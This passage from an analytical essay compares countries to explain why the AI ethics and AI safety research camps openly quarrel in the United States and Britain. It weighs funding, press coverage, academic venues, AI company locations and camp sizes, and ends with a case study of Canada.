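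The quarrel did not grow along with safety budgets, as it should have if money led directly to rivalry. A 2020 survey of activism by AI researchers still treated AI Now and the Center for Human-Compatible AI as parts of one community, five years after Open Philanthropy's first safety grants. The quarrel peaked in 2023, and nothing comparable followed when safety funding grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. In 2026 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose more than 50 member organisations want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", though a slogan is weak evidence of good relations between the camps. Donors may also have had a slower effect, because training enough people for two separate professions takes years, and the people who quarrelled in 2023 had spent those years apart.

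### Newspapers in different countries

A combative press could explain the split only if newspapers elsewhere covered AI differently. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Media in the six countries prioritised different risks. Within the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets also emphasised different risks, and both used politicised language.

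English is a major language of the press in at least five of those countries, so their differences are evidence against a single Anglophone way of covering AI. The American finding supports the structural explanation better. Someone who reads about biased algorithms mainly in left-leaning newspapers may come to see bias as a left-wing subject and distrust or defend it for that reason. But the two camps don't match party lines very well, since people on both the left and the right worry about superintelligence.

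João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared coverage of AI in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their results for June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. All three newspapers presented AI as inevitable but its direction as uncertain, described power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the technology.

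Dutch and Brazilian readers therefore got coverage about as dramatic as New Yorkers did, yet neither country seems to have had a comparable quarrel between the camps. Dramatic coverage is evidently not enough to cause one. The study covered only one newspaper per country, so it can't rule out differences in television or the popular press.

Tsimpoukis's *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* examined the French press and social media from 2012 to 2022, a period that ends just before the dispute between the ethics and safety camps. Digital companies and the government strongly influenced how people discussed AI, though other groups offered different views. In that setting, the obvious opponents for a critic are companies and the government, not safety researchers.

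Reporters asking members of one camp about the other probably mattered most in 2023, but none of these studies measured it. When *Rolling Stone* asked Hinton about Gebru's concerns, his answer became part of the quarrel, although he might never have written about her work otherwise. American outlets could do this more easily because many of the people involved were in the country and willing to talk. To test whether the American press is unusually combative, someone could count the articles in several languages in which a member of one camp criticises the other.

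### Conferences and university departments

Separate academic venues let each camp judge papers by its own standards. A FAccT reviewer reading a paper on deceptive models might ask who has been harmed so far, while a reviewer at a machine-learning conference reading an interview study of benefit claimants might ask for a benchmark. Researchers learn which questions to expect and write for people who won't ask the others.

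The main venues are international, however. FAccT has met in Seoul, Rio de Janeiro and Athens, and researchers worldwide submit to the same machine-learning conferences. Korean fairness and safety researchers have roughly the same choice of venues as their American counterparts. Separate conferences could explain why fairness and safety papers rarely cite each other, but not why the two camps quarrel more in the United States than in Korea.

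University departments differ more between countries than conferences do, but they don't closely match the camps either. Bostrom's former institute and the newer Institute for Ethics in AI both belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty. In China the clearest academic divide is between law faculties and engineering laboratories, and people in both worry about extreme risks. Scholars outside the United States face pressure to write for American reviewers, which came up in Radiya-Dixit and Christin's interviews. If anything, that pressure would spread American divisions to them.

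Universities are the weakest part of the structural explanation because co-authorship figures for each country are missing. They help explain why ethics and safety researchers are separated everywhere, but not why the two camps are rivals in the United States and Britain.

### Laboratories, values, freedom and numbers

The location of the leading AI companies is a serious alternative to the structural explanation. Most are in the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. People who live near these companies may work for them, resign from them or lobby the politicians who regulate them, so a disagreement over which harms to address first has immediate consequences. Gebru and Hinton both worked for Google. China also has leading companies and no public quarrel, but it restricts advocacy, so its example can't establish whether such companies would lead to a quarrel in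 a freer country.

Freedom to campaign is probably necessary for an open quarrel, but it clearly isn't enough to cause one. Rights groups in South Korea constantly criticize their government but have not criticized the safety institute's researchers. People in France and Japan have mostly not fought about superintelligence, though they are also free to do so.

The camps also have real disagreements about evidence and values that funding did not create. The EU's expert group disagreed about superintelligence before the European fund existed. In China, CAICT ranks loss of control fairly low, while Andrew Yao warns about it. People can evidently hold these opposing views anywhere. Their disagreements explain what the camps argue about, but not why the same disagreements led to two hostile groups in one place and only a footnote or a ranking in another.

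The size of the two camps may matter more than funding, media or universities. Suppose a large country has 1,000 people in each camp, and a small one has 300 ethics researchers and 30 safety researchers. The large country has a million possible pairs of opponents, and the small one has 9,000. If every pair were equally likely to quarrel, the large country would have about 111 times as many quarrels with only six times as many researchers. Real quarrels don't start at random, but when the safety camp is small, as in Japan, its critics have few people to quarrel with.

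The size of the camps depends partly on funding, because donors paid for much of the safety camp's growth. Size is therefore better treated as one of the ways funding has an effect. This makes the structural explanation more plausible but also more modest, because funding would matter by making both camps large, and it would be incidental that the money came from English-speaking countries.

| Country | Private donors for each camp | Size of the camps | Free to campaign | Leading AI companies | Open rivalry |
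|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Many | Both large | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Britain | Some, often American | Both fairly large | Yes | Yes | Some |
| France | Some, often foreign | Small safety camp | Yes | Mistral, somewhat behind | Little |
| South Korea | Few | Large rights movement, small safety camp | Yes | Somewhat behind | Little |
| China | Very few | Many safety researchers, few independent critics | No | Yes | Little in public |

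The two countries with the clearest rivalry have every feature in the table, so any one of those features, or all of them together, could be the cause. This makes it hard to defend the premise that nothing else explains the pattern. A country with only some of the features would be more informative.

### Canada

Canada comes closest, with free speech, a large English-language press and famous people in AI, but its AI funding has been mainly public. The federal government began a national AI strategy in 2017 with C$125 million, much of it for institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. Blottiere (2023), in a thesis on AI controversies in the Canadian and Quebec media, describes the investment, mainly in Quebec, as massive.

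Hinton spent most of his career at the University of Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio teaches at the Université de Montréal. Bengio helped produce the 2018 Montreal Declaration, whose principles include equity, privacy and democratic participation, before he became one of the best-known people to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Montreal also has an AI ethics institute. Deborah Raji, who audited face-analysis software with Buolamwini, studied in Toronto before making her career in the United States.

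Canada has an English-language press and freedom to campaign, but a clear Canadian version of the 2023 quarrel is hard to find, which suggests that those two conditions are not enough to cause one. News coverage may be part of the reason, because Canadian outlets in both English and French tended to leave out much of the controversy in research and policy debates. Blottiere found that coverage became more critical when early promises of a revolution produced few concrete results, but this disappointment with the technology differs from the complaints of both camps.

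This seems to support the structural explanation and the explanation based on AI companies equally well. Canada had both sets of concerns, public money and little rivalry, but its best-known AI company, Cohere, is also smaller than its American competitors. Canada is also hard to treat as a separate case. Hinton, a professor in Toronto, made his remark about Gebru's concerns to an American magazine, and until 2023 he worked for the same American company that she had left. If he counts as Canadian, then Canada supplied a leading participant in the American dispute despite decades of public research money.

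Canada is now getting more private money for AI safety. Bengio founded LawZero, a safety research organisation, in Montreal in 2025 with support from donors including Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who made his career in Toronto, start an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million more in the autumn for work on how countries other than the United States and China, presumably including Canada, can make AI safer.

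Canadian groups could not apply to Humanity AI's open call. Canada's safety camp may therefore grow quickly on private money while its ethics researchers still rely mainly on public grants. If the structural explanation is right, open hostility between the two should appear within a few years, even if no Canadian company catches up with the leading American ones.
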